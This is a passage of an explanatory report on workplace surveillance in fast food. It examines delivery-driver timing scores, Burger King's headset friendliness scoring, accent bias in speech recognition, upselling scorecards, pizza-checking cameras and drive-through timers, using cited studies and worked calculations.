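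If the gains are real, most of them must come from somewhere else, such as shorter gaps between accepting an order and leaving, fewer long stops, better dispatching or a quicker kitchen. This fits the explanation from Drivosity, which attributes shorter service times to managers seeing every stage of an order, including production. If so, a store might get much of the benefit by giving the timings to the manager without scoring the drivers.

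The claim about tips also depends on the number of orders, which doesn't rise just because drivers work faster. With the same number of orders, a store whose drivers make 12 to 24% more deliveries per hour needs about 11 to 19% fewer driver-hours. If the manager cuts shifts to match, the remaining drivers collect more tips per hour and the others lose work. If nobody's hours change, the drivers make the same number of deliveries and wait longer between them. All the drivers can earn more tips only if the store has a backlog of orders or its faster service attracts new customers.

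### Haste on foot and caution at the wheel

HustleTime often rewards a driver for speed within the same minute that DriveScore rewards them for restraint. Drivosity sensibly defends combining the two on the grounds that aggressive driving saves very little time, so drivers should look for savings outside the car, where rushing is less dangerous to other people. But Domino's once tried to combine fast delivery with careful driving, and the attempt went badly.

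For years Domino's guaranteed delivery within 30 minutes, and by the end it took $3 off the price of a late order. The company did not tell its drivers to speed. Its franchise manual stated in capital letters that fast delivery does not come from speeding and reckless driving, according to The Hustle's *The failure of the Domino’s 30-minute delivery guarantee*. Domino's said it required defensive driving classes, and MEL Magazine reports that one franchise hired an off-duty police officer to follow its drivers and check that they kept to the speed limit.

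However, the incentives favoured speed. Tasting Table's *Why Domino's Was Forced To Abandon Its Famous 30-Minute Delivery Promise* reports that pay and bonuses depended on how well stores met the guarantee. It also describes a 1985 crash in which a teenage driver with seven minutes left pulled into traffic and hit another car. The store manager gave the pizza to a second driver and said there was still time to deliver it.

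Domino's confirmed that it knew of 20 people who died in crashes involving its drivers in 1988. That number can't show how many deaths the guarantee caused, because there is no figure for the same drivers working without it. Thomas Monaghan, the company's president, maintained that Domino's was "the safest delivery company in the world."

A lawsuit led Domino's to end its 30-minute delivery guarantee. In December 1993, a St. Louis jury awarded Jean Kinder $750,000 in actual damages and $78 million in punitive damages. A Domino's driver had run a red light and hit her car in 1989. Kinder later settled for less. Monaghan dropped the guarantee within days of the verdict and, in the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Award Ends Domino’s 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*, called the award "the thing that put us over the edge". Domino's *Complete Company History* (2025) records that a satisfaction guarantee replaced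 it.

Monaghan's view of what makes deliveries timely also bears directly on HustleTime. In Deseret News' *Domino's Puts the Brakes on 30-Minute Deliveries* (1993), he attributed 80% of timely delivery to getting the pizza into the oven fast and called driving speed "a very insignificant part of it". If he was right, the guarantee put pressure on the wrong person, since the driver was the only one left who could try to make up time the kitchen had lost.

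HustleTime is better designed in this respect because it sets no deadline for the whole order and, unless Lot Time includes the return trip, doesn't time the driving. Two related features are closer to the old guarantee. DrivosityEDGE also gives drivers feedback on Customer Wait Time, which presumably includes both the kitchen's delay and the drive. Granbury Solutions' app shows drivers a countdown to the promised delivery time.

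DriveScore is a stronger check on speeding than a line in a manual, because it covers every trip. But it misses other kinds of rushing. Despite its name, Seatbelt Time doesn't check whether the seatbelt is fastened, so a driver can take a few seconds off it by pulling away before buckling up. Reversing out of a space without looking properly also saves time, and neither would lower the driver's DriveScore. DriveScore also wouldn't register a fall on a customer's steps. SAIF's *Delivery drivers*, a page of safety resources from an Oregon insurer, notes that drivers already face many slip, trip and fall hazards.

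A store could avoid rewarding those last few seconds by treating every time below a generous limit as equally good. If the limit on Seatbelt Time were four minutes, for example, a manager would still notice a driver who regularly takes ten, but drivers would gain nothing by running to the car.

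## Scoring how warmly a worker greets customers

A system that scores greetings has to use speech, because GPS units and motion sensors can't record what a worker says. The best-documented example in fast food is Burger King's BK Assistant, the platform behind the headset assistant Patty. It has counted phrases such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" to produce a friendliness score.

Patty's friendliness score attracted most of the criticism. Most of its other functions are unrelated to manners and fairly uncontroversial. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Patty recites recipes, tells the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke, and passes on a complaint when a customer reports a messy bathroom by QR code.

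### From the microphone to the manager

The company says the system starts listening when a customer pulls up to order and stops when the car drives away. NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers* (2026), a trade association's summary of an NBC News report, adds that BK Assistant won't listen to all employees' conversations. Colleagues should therefore be able to talk without being monitored while the lane is empty. But in a busy lane the next car often arrives before the last one has left, so there may be few gaps at dinner time. A remark to the kitchen while a customer is choosing would also fall within the listening period.

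The software then transcribes the conversation and looks for the phrases. Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, told The Verge that the company chose them by asking franchisees and customers how to measure friendliness, according to Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile*. Roux said the company used their answers to train the assistant.

Finally, the software combines the counts into a friendliness score, and a manager can ask Patty for the score of a restaurant or a shift. Burger King hasn't published the formula. The score could be the share of orders that contain all three phrases, the share of expected phrases that the software found, or something else. The choice of formula makes a large difference to a worker whose speech the software often gets wrong.

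"Please" is an odd word to count, because at a drive-through mostly customers say it. The speaker post picks up the customer's voice and the headset picks up the worker's, so a well-designed system can keep the two apart. In a system that doesn't, polite customers will raise the restaurant's score.

### OpenAI's part and the plan to measure tone

A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Patty runs on "an OpenAI base model with the brand's proprietary in-house architecture". A base model is a general-purpose language model that a customer adapts to its own needs. It is unclear from this statement whether OpenAI's model also transcribes the greetings and counts the phrases, or only handles Patty's conversations with staff. A franchisee who wants to know the error rate could ask Burger King which program transcribes the greetings and who tested it in a drive-through.

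Burger King decided what counts as friendly. Even if a language model found every "thank you", the total might still be a poor measure of how customers felt about the service.

Roux has described the phrases as a starting point, calling keywords "one mechanism that was used to iterate on how to define friendliness" in the NBC interview that NACS quotes. According to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*, Roux also said the company was "iterating" on ways to capture tone of voice. Tone would be much harder to score than keywords, because two people who agree that a recording contains the word "welcome" may disagree about whether it sounded warm.

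### How far the rollout has got

In February 2026, Burger King was testing the headsets in 500 US restaurants, about 7% of its 7,000. The friendliness score may have covered fewer restaurants. In *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Is Designed to Be Helpful*, Sherry quotes a company statement that Burger King had explored counting keywords in "some of the locations" in the pilot.

Sources differ on what Burger King plans to roll out by the end of the year. In BNN Bloomberg's *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year* (2026), a company spokesperson says that Patty should reach all US restaurants by then, and many of the 380 Canadian ones at around the same time. Durbin and NACS describe a year-end target for the wider platform, which NACS says has web and app versions. A manager can check stock in the app without a headset analysing greetings, so Burger King could meet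 the platform target and still have many restaurants with no friendliness score.

That deadline is now a few weeks away, and the 500 restaurants reported in February still appear to be the latest public count. On its August earnings call, Restaurant Brands International (2026), Burger King's parent company, discussed the chain's US service at some length, but it talked about people and didn't mention BK Assistant. Every Burger King restaurant now has a "Your Way Champion", a general manager whose redefined job includes welcoming customers and checking that orders are right, according to MediaPost's *Burger King Launches Whopper Guarantee, Guest-Focused 'Champion' Role* (2026). The omission is a little surprising, because the executive chairman, Patrick Doyle, had called BK Assistant "a game changer" six months earlier. But executives choose what to highlight on these calls, so it isn't evidence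 that the rollout has stalled.

Other chains may soon have fewer human greetings to score. Taco Bell scaled back its AI ordering in 2025 after customers played tricks on it, such as asking for 18,000 cups of water. But by October 2026, software was taking orders at more than 890 of its drive-throughs, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). When software greets the customer, the worker says only a few words at the window.

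### What Burger King says the score is for

Burger King and its parent company, Restaurant Brands International, described the tool to investors and to reporters within a few days of each other, emphasizing different things to each. *RBI Reaffirms Growth Algorithm* (Restaurant Brands International, 2026) is the press release from the investor event, and *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru* (Fisher, 2026) reports what the company told the BBC.

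| Where the statement appeared | What it said |
|---|---|
| Doyle's speech to investors (BNN Bloomberg) | "Are they being friendly? Are they saying welcome?" |
| Company video, in Patty's voice (Sherry) | "the team's friendliness scores were the highest this week!" |
| Press release for investors (Restaurant Brands International) | Lists guidelines, inventory and "compliance tracking", with no mention of friendliness |
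| Roux's interview with The Verge (Gizmodo) | "This is all meant to be a coaching tool." |
| Statement to Inc. (Sherry) | "not designed to track or evaluate employees saying specific words or phrases" |
| Later in the statement to Inc. (Sherry) | "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts" |
| Statements to the BBC (Fisher) | Not intended to record conversations or assess individuals; results combined by team |

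Most of these are compatible. A company can score teams without scoring individuals, and it can use the team scores for coaching. The video doesn't conflict with the promise about individuals, because Patty reports a result for the whole team.

The first statement to Inc. is harder to accept, because the same spokesperson then said the company had explored using "aggregated keywords". Software can't count how often employees say "thank you" without detecting that an employee said it. A charitable reading is that "employees" meant named employees, in which case the company should have said so.

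Software can transcribe a greeting, add one to a count and delete the sound, which helps protect workers' privacy. But a team that thinks its score is wrong then cannot play back the evening's orders and count the greetings. One compromise would be to keep a small random sample of recordings for a few days and use it only to test the software.

### Tying a phrase to one worker

To score an individual, the system would need to know who was speaking. It could find out in at least three ways:

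- Each worker signs in to a headset at the start of a shift.
- The software matches the time of a greeting to the staff rota and to whoever was logged in at the till.
- The software recognises workers by their voices, using a stored voiceprint, which some laws treat as sensitive data.

Burger King hasn't announced that it does any of these. But Gizmodo reports that BK Assistant combines data from the tills, employee schedules and drive-through conversations. That is most of what the second method needs. In the company's video, Patty also suggests who could cover for a sick colleague, so it evidently has access to information about individual staff.

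A manager may not need any of this to link a friendliness score to a particular worker. PYMNTS describes the dinner rush at a Taco Bell without AI ordering, where one worker with a headset takes orders from a line of cars. If a Burger King restaurant staffs its drive-thru the same way, a shift's friendliness score is mostly one person's, and the manager knows who that person was.

Even in a larger team, comparing shifts can reveal how an individual performs. Suppose four workers each handle a quarter of the orders, and the team scores 80. On another day, a colleague replaces one of them and the team scores 75. If the other three performed as before, the replacement scored 20 points lower than the person they replaced. One pair of shifts would be weak evidence, since scores also vary with the weather and the length of the queue, but a few months of rotas would provide dozens of such comparisons.

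Whether a promise not to score individuals holds depends on what managers can look up. Burger King could make such a promise much more credible by not showing a score for any period in which fewer than, say, five people wore a headset. Most restaurants would then see weekly scores instead of scores by shift.

### What small recognition errors do to a score

Suppose a worker says all three phrases in every order, and the software detects each one 95% of the time. It will credit the worker with all three in 86% of orders (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An equally polite worker would get full credit in only 61% of orders if the software detected each phrase 85% of the time, perhaps because of the worker's accent.

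This calculation assumes that missing one phrase doesn't make the software more likely to miss the next. But errors probably occur together, because a noisy engine can drown out a whole conversation. In the extreme case, where the software catches either all three phrases or none, the two workers would score 95% and 85%, a gap of 10 points. The true gap would therefore probably lie between 10 and 25 points.

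The gap also depends on how the score is calculated. If the score were the share of individual phrases detected, the gap would be 10 points whether or not the errors clustered. A chain can therefore limit the effect of recognition errors by counting phrases separately instead of giving credit only for a full set.

Errors of this size can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the software detects one worker's speech 95% of the time, but the worker leaves out one of the phrases in a quarter of orders. If the errors are independent, this worker gets full credit in 64% of orders and ranks above the colleague who never leaves anything out but scores 61%. More data won't correct this.

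Combining the results by team helps a worker whose colleagues' speech the software recognizes well. It helps much less at a restaurant where most of the staff share an accent the software recognizes poorly, and that restaurant will score lower than an equally friendly one elsewhere. Comparing a restaurant only with its own past results would avoid most of that problem, as long as the staff and the software stayed roughly the same.

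### Accents, dialects, disabilities and noise

Gaps of this kind are well documented, although the studies tested general-purpose software, not drive-through headsets. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. This is the most relevant finding for Burger King, because it means a fixed script doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The software can still have more trouble with one group's pronunciation.

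Those systems are now old. Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. They found that it made fewer errors with native speakers of English than with non-native speakers. It also did better with American accents than with British or Australian ones, and with people reading aloud than with conversation. Whether Patty uses Whisper is not public, so these results show what to test for but not Patty's error rate.

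Transcripts can also include words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They report that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and that this happened more with speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. Something similar might happen to a worker who stammers or needs time to find a word, though the study didn't test that.

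Noise can also make a speech recogniser transcribe words nobody said. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) played Whisper sounds that contained no speech, and the same few phrases, including "thank you", kept appearing in the transcripts. If a friendliness score relies on a recogniser with this fault, the noise of a lorry idling at the window could raise it.

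Drive-through software is improving quickly, so these figures may change. Checkers & Rally's uses a voice system that takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month. The share of orders in which a worker had to step in has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). This evidence concerns customers' speech, but a worker's greeting should be easier for software to follow than an order shouted from a car, because the worker speaks into a headset a few centimetres from the mouth.

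A worker who greets a Spanish-speaking customer with "bienvenidos" is being hospitable, but gets no credit if the list of phrases is only in English. "Hi there, take your time" also gets no credit if it isn't on the list. A language model could recognise such alternatives, which would make the score fairer to people who don't follow the script, but workers could no longer predict or check what earns credit.

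A franchisee can run its own short test without waiting for published research. If staff agree, it could record about 100 greetings from each of them in the lane and have a person count the phrases the software missed. This would usually reveal a gap as large as that between 95% and 85%. Because the test briefly measures individuals, the franchisee should keep the results from anyone who decides on shifts or discipline.

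### Inferring emotion from a voice

If Burger King starts scoring tone of voice, its software will have a much harder task than finding words. Developers usually train such programs on recordings that human listeners have labelled with emotions such as happy, angry or neutral. The programs do well when actors perform the emotions clearly. Ordinary speech is harder because people often sound only slightly pleased or annoyed, and listeners disagree about what they hear.

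A 2025 research competition asked teams to sort clips of natural speech from podcasts into eight emotional categories. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did better than 95% of submissions, with a macro-F1 score a little above 0.4. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed emotions and false detections, gives every emotion equal weight, and equals 1 for perfect performance. The system did far better than guessing, but it is not nearly accurate enough to score a worker's greetings individually.

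Telling a warm greeting from a curt one is easier than sorting speech into eight emotions, so a tool for drive-throughs might do better. But podcasts are usually recorded with good microphones and without engine noise, so their speech may be easier to classify.

A more basic issue is that the labels record what listeners thought the speaker felt. Even a perfect program would therefore learn to reproduce listeners' impressions rather than detect the speaker's feelings. Those impressions depend on who is listening. In HR Reporter's *‘Do you want some privacy with that?’*, Aida Abraha, a doctoral researcher who studies AI regulation and work, says that politeness and friendliness are "not neutral but culturally shaped". If the people labeling the recordings think flat intonation sounds rude, the program will mark down every worker who speaks that way, including some whose accent or disability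 causes it. The European Union bans most uses of AI to infer emotions at work, partly because of doubts about the science.

### Is it pseudoscience?

Mayu Tobin-Miyaji called friendliness scoring "sort of pseudoscience", a criticism that EPIC reposted. It applies most strongly to software that claims to detect a feeling in a voice. It also applies to some extent to counting phrases, since the name "friendliness score" overstates what a tally of three expressions measures. Consulting franchisees and customers was a sensible way to choose what to count, but Burger King hasn't published any evidence that customers find restaurants with higher scores friendlier.

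The best reply is that the software doesn't need to detect what anybody feels. A restaurant sells customers an experience, and whether the worker said "welcome" can be checked. The realistic alternative is often a manager's impression or a visit from a mystery shopper, whom the company pays to pose as a customer and grade the service. A mystery shopper sees a handful of orders and may be prejudiced too. Software applies the same rule to thousands of orders, and engineers can measure and reduce its errors.

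Adam Seth Litwin, who studies industrial relations at Cornell University and is otherwise critical of Patty, suggests in HR Reporter that its greatest benefit may be the detailed record of "what gets said, what works, what slows people down". A company could use that record to find out whether greetings make any difference to customers, which a mystery shopper's notes could not establish.

This reply seems right about what the technology could do, but it doesn't justify the current score, because the company would first have to check it. Burger King could reasonably do that by asking a random sample of customers to rate how friendly the service was and comparing their ratings with the software's scores for the same visits. If the two barely matched, the company should call the number a phrase count. If they matched well for some groups of workers and badly for others, it shouldn't use the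 number to compare workers.

Burger King has other evidence of what its customers think. In February its parent company said the chain had climbed from 10th to 6th place in industry rankings of guest experience under a plan launched in 2022. On the August call, an executive thought it had tied for first among burger chains in the American Customer Satisfaction Index, a large consumer survey. The company credited years of work on operations, food, restaurants and marketing. Patty was in only 500 restaurants when the company reported the climb to 6th place, so most of that climb must have happened without it.

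### Whether customers value counted courtesy

Sociologists studied required friendliness long before software scored it. *The Managed Heart* (1983), by Arlie Hochschild, introduced the term "emotional labour" for the effort of producing the feelings or expressions that a job demands. The book drew heavily on the work of flight attendants. Hochschild distinguished two ways of doing this labour. In surface acting, a worker displays a feeling they don't have. In deep acting, the worker tries to feel it, for example by imagining that a rude passenger is afraid of flying.

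A phrase count can't distinguish surface acting (faking a feeling) from deep acting (trying to feel it), and gives full marks to even the most mechanical surface acting. *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined 95 samples and found that surface acting was associated with more strain, less favourable attitudes to the job and slightly worse performance. Deep acting was only weakly associated with strain, and was associated with higher customer satisfaction. These are correlations, and part of the explanation may be that exhausted workers are more likely to fake a smile. Still, they give a company little reason to encourage more surface acting.

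Customers can often tell a real smile from a fake one. In *Is "Service With a Smile" Enough?* (2005), Grandey, Fisk and colleagues showed people videos of a hotel clerk checking in a guest. Viewers found the clerk friendlier when the smiles seemed authentic, but authenticity made them more satisfied only when the clerk also did the job well. A sincere "thank you" is unlikely to satisfy a drive-through customer who got the wrong burger.

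The study closest to Burger King's score is *Untangling the Relationship Between Displayed Emotions and Organizational Sales* (Sutton and Rafaeli, 1988), which used observations of how often clerks in 576 convenience stores greeted customers, thanked them, smiled and made eye contact. Sutton and Rafaeli expected the friendlier stores to sell more, but found that they sold less. After spending time in stores, they concluded that busy stores made clerks less friendly, rather than that friendliness reduced sales. When a queue was long, clerks and customers both wanted the transaction to be quick, and a neutral manner was normal.

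If the same is true of drive-throughs, the friendliness score will fall in every dinner rush, even if nobody's attitude has changed. A manager who compares Friday evening with Tuesday afternoon would be measuring how long the queue was, and one who pushes the Friday team to match Tuesday's score may be asking for something that waiting customers don't want. It would be fairer to compare the same hour of the same weekday, with a similar number of cars.

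Courtesy still matters, and counting it may help. A new worker may not realise that they skip the greeting when nervous, and a private reminder could fix that within a week. Stacey Cadigan, a partner at the advisory firm ISG, told HR Reporter that immediate coaching can be "extremely valuable" for new staff. But Cadigan warned that a constant voice in the ear could overload some workers and make conversations more robotic. David Pullara, a business consultant who teaches marketing at York University in Toronto, told The Canadian Press that it is nearly impossible to give a customer full attention while a second voice is talking. Pullara would use Patty for training and role play when no customers are waiting.

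That suggestion also makes the measure's weaknesses matter less. In a practice session a mistaken count does no harm, because the worker knows what they said and can ignore it. The trainer can listen for what the phrase count leaves out, such as whether the worker let the customer finish the order.

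## Scoring sales offers and kitchen work

It is easier to check whether a worker offered a larger drink than whether the worker sounded friendly. The headset picks up the offer, and if the customer says yes, the larger drink appears on the bill.

Riley, the system that Chang described at KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen, scores individual workers on these offers. Hoptix, a surveillance company, makes Riley. Most public information about the system comes from one Forbes investigation in early 2024, which other outlets retold. According to AfroTech, at least 100 US restaurants had it at the time. Riley also covers some kitchen work. Sumability's *Fast Food Chains Install AI Systems to Track Workers' Metrics* lists how quickly staff prepare food and how much of it they waste.

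### From an offer to an individual score

Hoptix doesn't seem to have published Riley's method. Any system that scores sales offers has to determine whether the customer could have bought more, whether the worker offered more, whether the customer accepted, and which worker was speaking.

A scoring system detects the worker's offer from the audio. Workers phrase offers in many ways, from "Would you like to make that a large?" to just "Large?", so searching for a few fixed expressions, as Burger King's Patty does, would miss many of them. The customer's answer is also in the audio, but replies like "I'm good" and "go on, then" are easy to misread, so sales records from the till are more reliable. These can still mislead. If a customer turns down a larger meal and then asks for a milkshake, the till records an extra item, and a crude program might credit the worker for it.

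Hoptix openly scores individual workers, whereas Burger King has said that Patty doesn't. Hoptix founder Ken Bianchi told Forbes that a restaurant can "start to see who's converting the most". A Hoptix case study that Chang quotes describes "individual performance scores, all backed by video and audio clips for reference". A worker who disputes a score can ask the manager to play back the clip, but the restaurant has to store recordings of its staff and customers.

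### Two measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is offers per eligible order, the share of suitable orders in which the worker suggested something. Another is acceptances per offer, the share of those suggestions that customers accepted. These measures can rank two workers in opposite order, as in this invented example.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible orders | 200 | 200 |
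| Offers made | 160 | 40 |
| Offers accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Offers per eligible order | 80% | 20% |
| Acceptances per offer | 5% | 30% |
| Acceptances per eligible order | 4% | 6% |

Worker A asks almost everyone whether they want an apple pie. Worker B asks only when something goes with the order, and sells more.

The acceptance rates in the example come from *Your drive-thru isn't broken; it's invisible* (MacLennan, 2026). Michael MacLennan spent months listening to orders in drive-through lanes before co-founding Arc, which sells software that measures these conversations. He reports that fewer than 10% of orders included a meaningful suggestion, and that customers accepted 4% to 5% of the generic offers workers added at the end. Acceptance could reach 20% to 40% when a suggestion fitted the order and came at the right moment. At one restaurant, a dessert offer that sold 5% of the time did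 far better once staff made it earlier in the conversation.

These figures come from a vendor, and the gap probably overstates the benefit of good timing, because workers may save their best suggestions for customers who already seem willing to buy.

A worker can also inflate the number of offers by asking everyone the same question, or get a perfect acceptance rate by making only one offer all week, to a regular who always says yes. Acceptances per eligible order, the last row of the table, is harder to inflate because it is the product of the other two measures. However, it still counts a cheap pie the same as an expensive meal upgrade, and it doesn't account for customers who find the question annoying. AfroTech reports that Riley's scorecard led to cash bonuses both for making the most suggestions and for having the most accepted, so each worker in this example would have won one.

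The score should count only eligible orders. A customer who has already ordered a large can't accept a larger size, and a member of the loyalty programme can't join it again. If 40 customers out of 100 have already ordered a large and the worker makes an offer to each of the other 60, the correct score is 100%, but software that divides by all orders would give 60%.

If a worker makes every offer but the speech recognition software misses a fifth of them because of the worker's accent, the worker scores 80% for offers. Their acceptance rate would hardly change, as long as the software misses accepted and refused offers equally often.

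Luck affects acceptance rates more because they are based on fewer events, so a weekly ranking by acceptance rate would largely reflect chance. If two workers each make 40 offers and every customer has a 25% chance of accepting, the workers' acceptance rates will differ by at least 10 percentage points about a third of the time. At the rate MacLennan observed, a worker would need more than 400 orders to make 40 meaningful offers.

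### The 3% rise at five Dairy Queens

The main public evidence that Riley increases sales is a remark by Andrew Valkanoff, who owned five Dairy Queens in North Carolina and said sales rose 3% after he introduced it. Valkanoff told Forbes, "Every nickel right now in my business matters." Retellings of his remark don't include the period measured, the sales before Riley, or whether menu prices changed. A 3% price increase would have raised sales by the same amount if he had sold as much food as before.

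Suppose the average order is $10 and an accepted offer adds $1.50. To raise the average order by 3%, or 30 cents, upselling would have had to persuade one customer in five to buy an extra they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Generic offers with a 5% acceptance rate would add less than 1%, even if staff made one in every order. Well-chosen offers with a 30% acceptance rate would be enough if staff made them in two-thirds of orders. That is possible, but it would be a very large improvement on what MacLennan heard.

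Crediting Riley with the growth would require evidence that similar Dairy Queens without it grew by less over the same months. Riley may have added 2 percentage points if those restaurants grew by 1%, but it added nothing if they also grew by 3%. Five restaurants are too few to be confident either way. If growth at individual restaurants typically differs from the average by 5 percentage points, the averages of two groups of five will typically differ by about 3 points by chance.

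Ideally, the comparison restaurants would pay bonuses too, because cash for selling more might raise sales without microphones. Christl found that Oracle's till software can already rank staff by average sale. An owner deciding whether to buy Riley needs to know what the recordings add to an ordinary sales bonus, and whether the extra profit covers the subscription.

The comparison would also have to run long enough to show whether any improvement lasts. König, who has reviewed research on workplace monitoring, told Scientific American that monitored workers might briefly do better but tend to return to their normal routines. A 3% rise in the first two months, for example, might be gone by the sixth.

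### Riley since 2024

It is unclear how many restaurants use Riley today. The 2024 figure of about 100 appears to be the latest public count. An undated directory profile, The Org's *Ken Bianchi*, describes Bianchi's time as chief executive of Hoptix in the past tense. This is weak evidence about the company, since a business can continue after its founder leaves or sells it.

Dairy Queen, meanwhile, has been moving towards software that makes the offers itself. In April 2026 it was expanding Presto's order-taking chatbot to several dozen franchised restaurants, out of roughly 3,000 drive-throughs in the US and Canada. One aim was more consistent upselling, according to NACS's *Dairy Queen to Expand AI Ordering Technology* (2026). Taco Bell already uses such software much more widely, so systems like Riley may matter most at restaurants that can't afford a chatbot or don't want one.

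### Checking a pizza from above

Kitchen staff rarely talk to customers, so scoring their work depends mainly on cameras and clocks. Domino's introduced its DOM Pizza Checker in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. Best of AI, a news summary site, describes an overhead camera that checks whether workers have added the correct toppings. AfroTech says the software also checks how workers distributed the toppings.

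Such a system photographs the pizza, uses image recognition to identify the toppings and their positions, and compares the result with the recipe or the customer's order. Toppings suit automatic checking much better than greetings do, because people looking at the same pizza will mostly agree on whether it has mushrooms. But melted cheese can hide the ham, and software without the order details will treat onions left off at the customer's request as a mistake.

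Most of an accurate program's flags can still be wrong when real mistakes are rare. Suppose 2% of pizzas have a fault, and the program catches 90% of these but also flags 3% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 pizzas, it would flag 18 faulty ones and 29 good ones. These rates are invented, since Domino's error rates don't appear in the coverage. If a worker looks at each flagged pizza again before it goes out, checking each of the 29 good ones takes a few seconds, and the store catches 18 mistakes that would have reached customers.

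The same flags would be a poor basis for ranking workers. The photograph doesn't show who made the pizza, and in a busy store one person may stretch the dough while another adds the toppings. Whoever makes the most heavily customised orders may get more mistaken flags than other workers.

### A clock for the whole crew

Drive-through timers are older and simpler than any of these systems. A sensor, often a loop of wire under the road surface, detects a car at the speaker post, and another detects it at the window. The timer measures the time between the two detections and shows it on a screen in the restaurant, usually against a target that the chain or the franchisee sets. That time includes ordering, cooking, packing and paying, so the target applies to the whole crew, and a slow time doesn't show which step caused the delay.

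The drive-through time also includes delays the crew didn't cause. A family that orders six meals increases its own time and the time of every car behind it. Crews can also improve the figure without serving anyone faster by asking a driver to pull forward and wait in a parking space, which clears the window and stops the timer.

Timers can conflict with upselling scores. MacLennan found that drive-through crews are judged mainly on speed, and that many workers stop making suggestions after hearing "no" repeatedly. When the lane is full, they may be right to stop. Suppose taking an order is the slowest step and lasts 45 seconds, so the restaurant can serve 80 cars an hour. If an offer and its answer add six seconds, the maximum falls to about 71. At $10 an order, the restaurant loses roughly $90 an hour, while the offers bring in about $5 an hour if 5% of customers accept, or $32 if 30% do.

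The six seconds barely matter when only one car is waiting. The same is true when the kitchen is the slowest step, because the customer would have waited for the food anyway. A restaurant that uses both scores should leave out offers during the busiest periods, or a worker will lose points on one score for doing well on the other.

### What Yum Brands records in its kitchens

There is little public information about monitoring at Yum Brands, and some of the coverage is probably wrong. *Chips on chips* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that in March 2025 Yum announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia to use AI in drive-through ordering and internal operations. Yum's technology chief, Dausch, told Fortune (2026) in August that the company was reviewing what it takes to run a restaurant and "finding every way we possibly can to automate those things". Automating a task is different from scoring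 the person who does it, though the same camera could be used for both.

Wilkins wrote that a Yum system was designed to track spillage and kitchen efficiency, and linked to an earlier Futurism article. In that article, however, the system that tracks kitchen speed and wasted food is Riley, which Forbes investigated, and what Yum's own software tracks "will be anyone's guess". Wilkins may have attributed Riley's functions to Yum's software, which would be an easy mistake because Riley ran in franchised Taco Bells and KFCs.

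Around 1,500 franchisees operate Yum's 63,000 restaurants, and they can buy their own tools. Charter Foods, which runs more than 400 fast-food restaurants in nine US states, has adopted Coach AI from PAR Technology. NewsNation's *Taco Bell, KFC franchisee using AI to improve customer experience* describes the product as a more efficient way for operators to process data. To find out what a restaurant records, a Taco Bell worker would do better to ask the franchisee than to rely on Yum's announcements.

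### Time spent in the bathroom

Waite lists "how long you spend in the bathroom" among the behaviours that fast-food companies turn into data, though no named fast-food system appears to measure it. The Futurism article also mentions tracking bathroom breaks, but as something corporations do in general.

The closest documented feature to a bathroom timer is in Oracle's restaurant software, which can show how often waiting staff come back late from a break. Other systems could record a bathroom visit by accident, which is a real privacy problem but a different one from timing bathroom visits by design. If a delivery driver accepts an order and then goes to the bathroom before leaving, HustleTime would add those minutes to their Seatbelt Time. A manager would see only a slow departure, and the driver would have to explain it.

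### Assistants that answer questions

Some restaurant AI doesn't score anybody. Starbucks baristas can ask an assistant called Green Dot Assist for a recipe or for help with a procedure instead of searching a computer or a laminated sheet. Unlike Riley, which gives managers information about workers, Green Dot Assist gives information to the workers themselves, according to Starbucks.

One product can both assist workers and score them, as Patty does when it recites a recipe to a worker and reports a friendliness score to a manager. An assistant could also become a scoring system without any change staff would notice. If it logs questions and a manager can look up how often each barista asked for the same recipe, the manager has a crude measure of who is slow to learn. Workers would then have a reason to guess instead of asking, which would defeat the assistant's purpose. An employer can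 prevent this by keeping names out of the log.

### Understaffing and the coaching reply

Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society objected to Riley, arguing that what managers call productivity problems in fast food are "often a result of severe understaffing". Mateescu worried that surveillance would squeeze workers further where "there's hardly anything left to squeeze".

Companies that sell to restaurants describe the same shortage of time. Intel's *Americana Restaurants Drive-Thru, Faster with AI*, a customer story about a company that runs KFC outlets in the United Arab Emirates, says staff miss chances to upsell because they "don't have time to interact fully with the customer". Intel has an interest in presenting software as the solution, but its explanation supports Mateescu's.

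Understaffing can also raise timer readings out of proportion to the capacity lost. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time a car spends in the lane is one hour divided by the number of cars the crew can serve in an hour minus the number that arrive. If the crew can serve 60 and 50 arrive, the average is 6 minutes. If a colleague calls in sick and the crew can serve only 54, it rises to 15 minutes. Losing a tenth of capacity has more than doubled the wait, even though the remaining workers are going as fast as before. Real queues would grow less, because some drivers leave when they see a long line.

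Hoptix responds that Riley is for coaching. Bianchi called it a training platform on which a restaurant can study "the best of the best and what they're doing", and the Hoptix case study describes general managers who listened more intently and shared praise. MacLennan makes a similar case with the example of Mary, who worked at a Burger King and a KFC across the street from each other. Regulars sought her out at both. She knew customers' names and orders, but nobody had a way to teach those habits to other workers.

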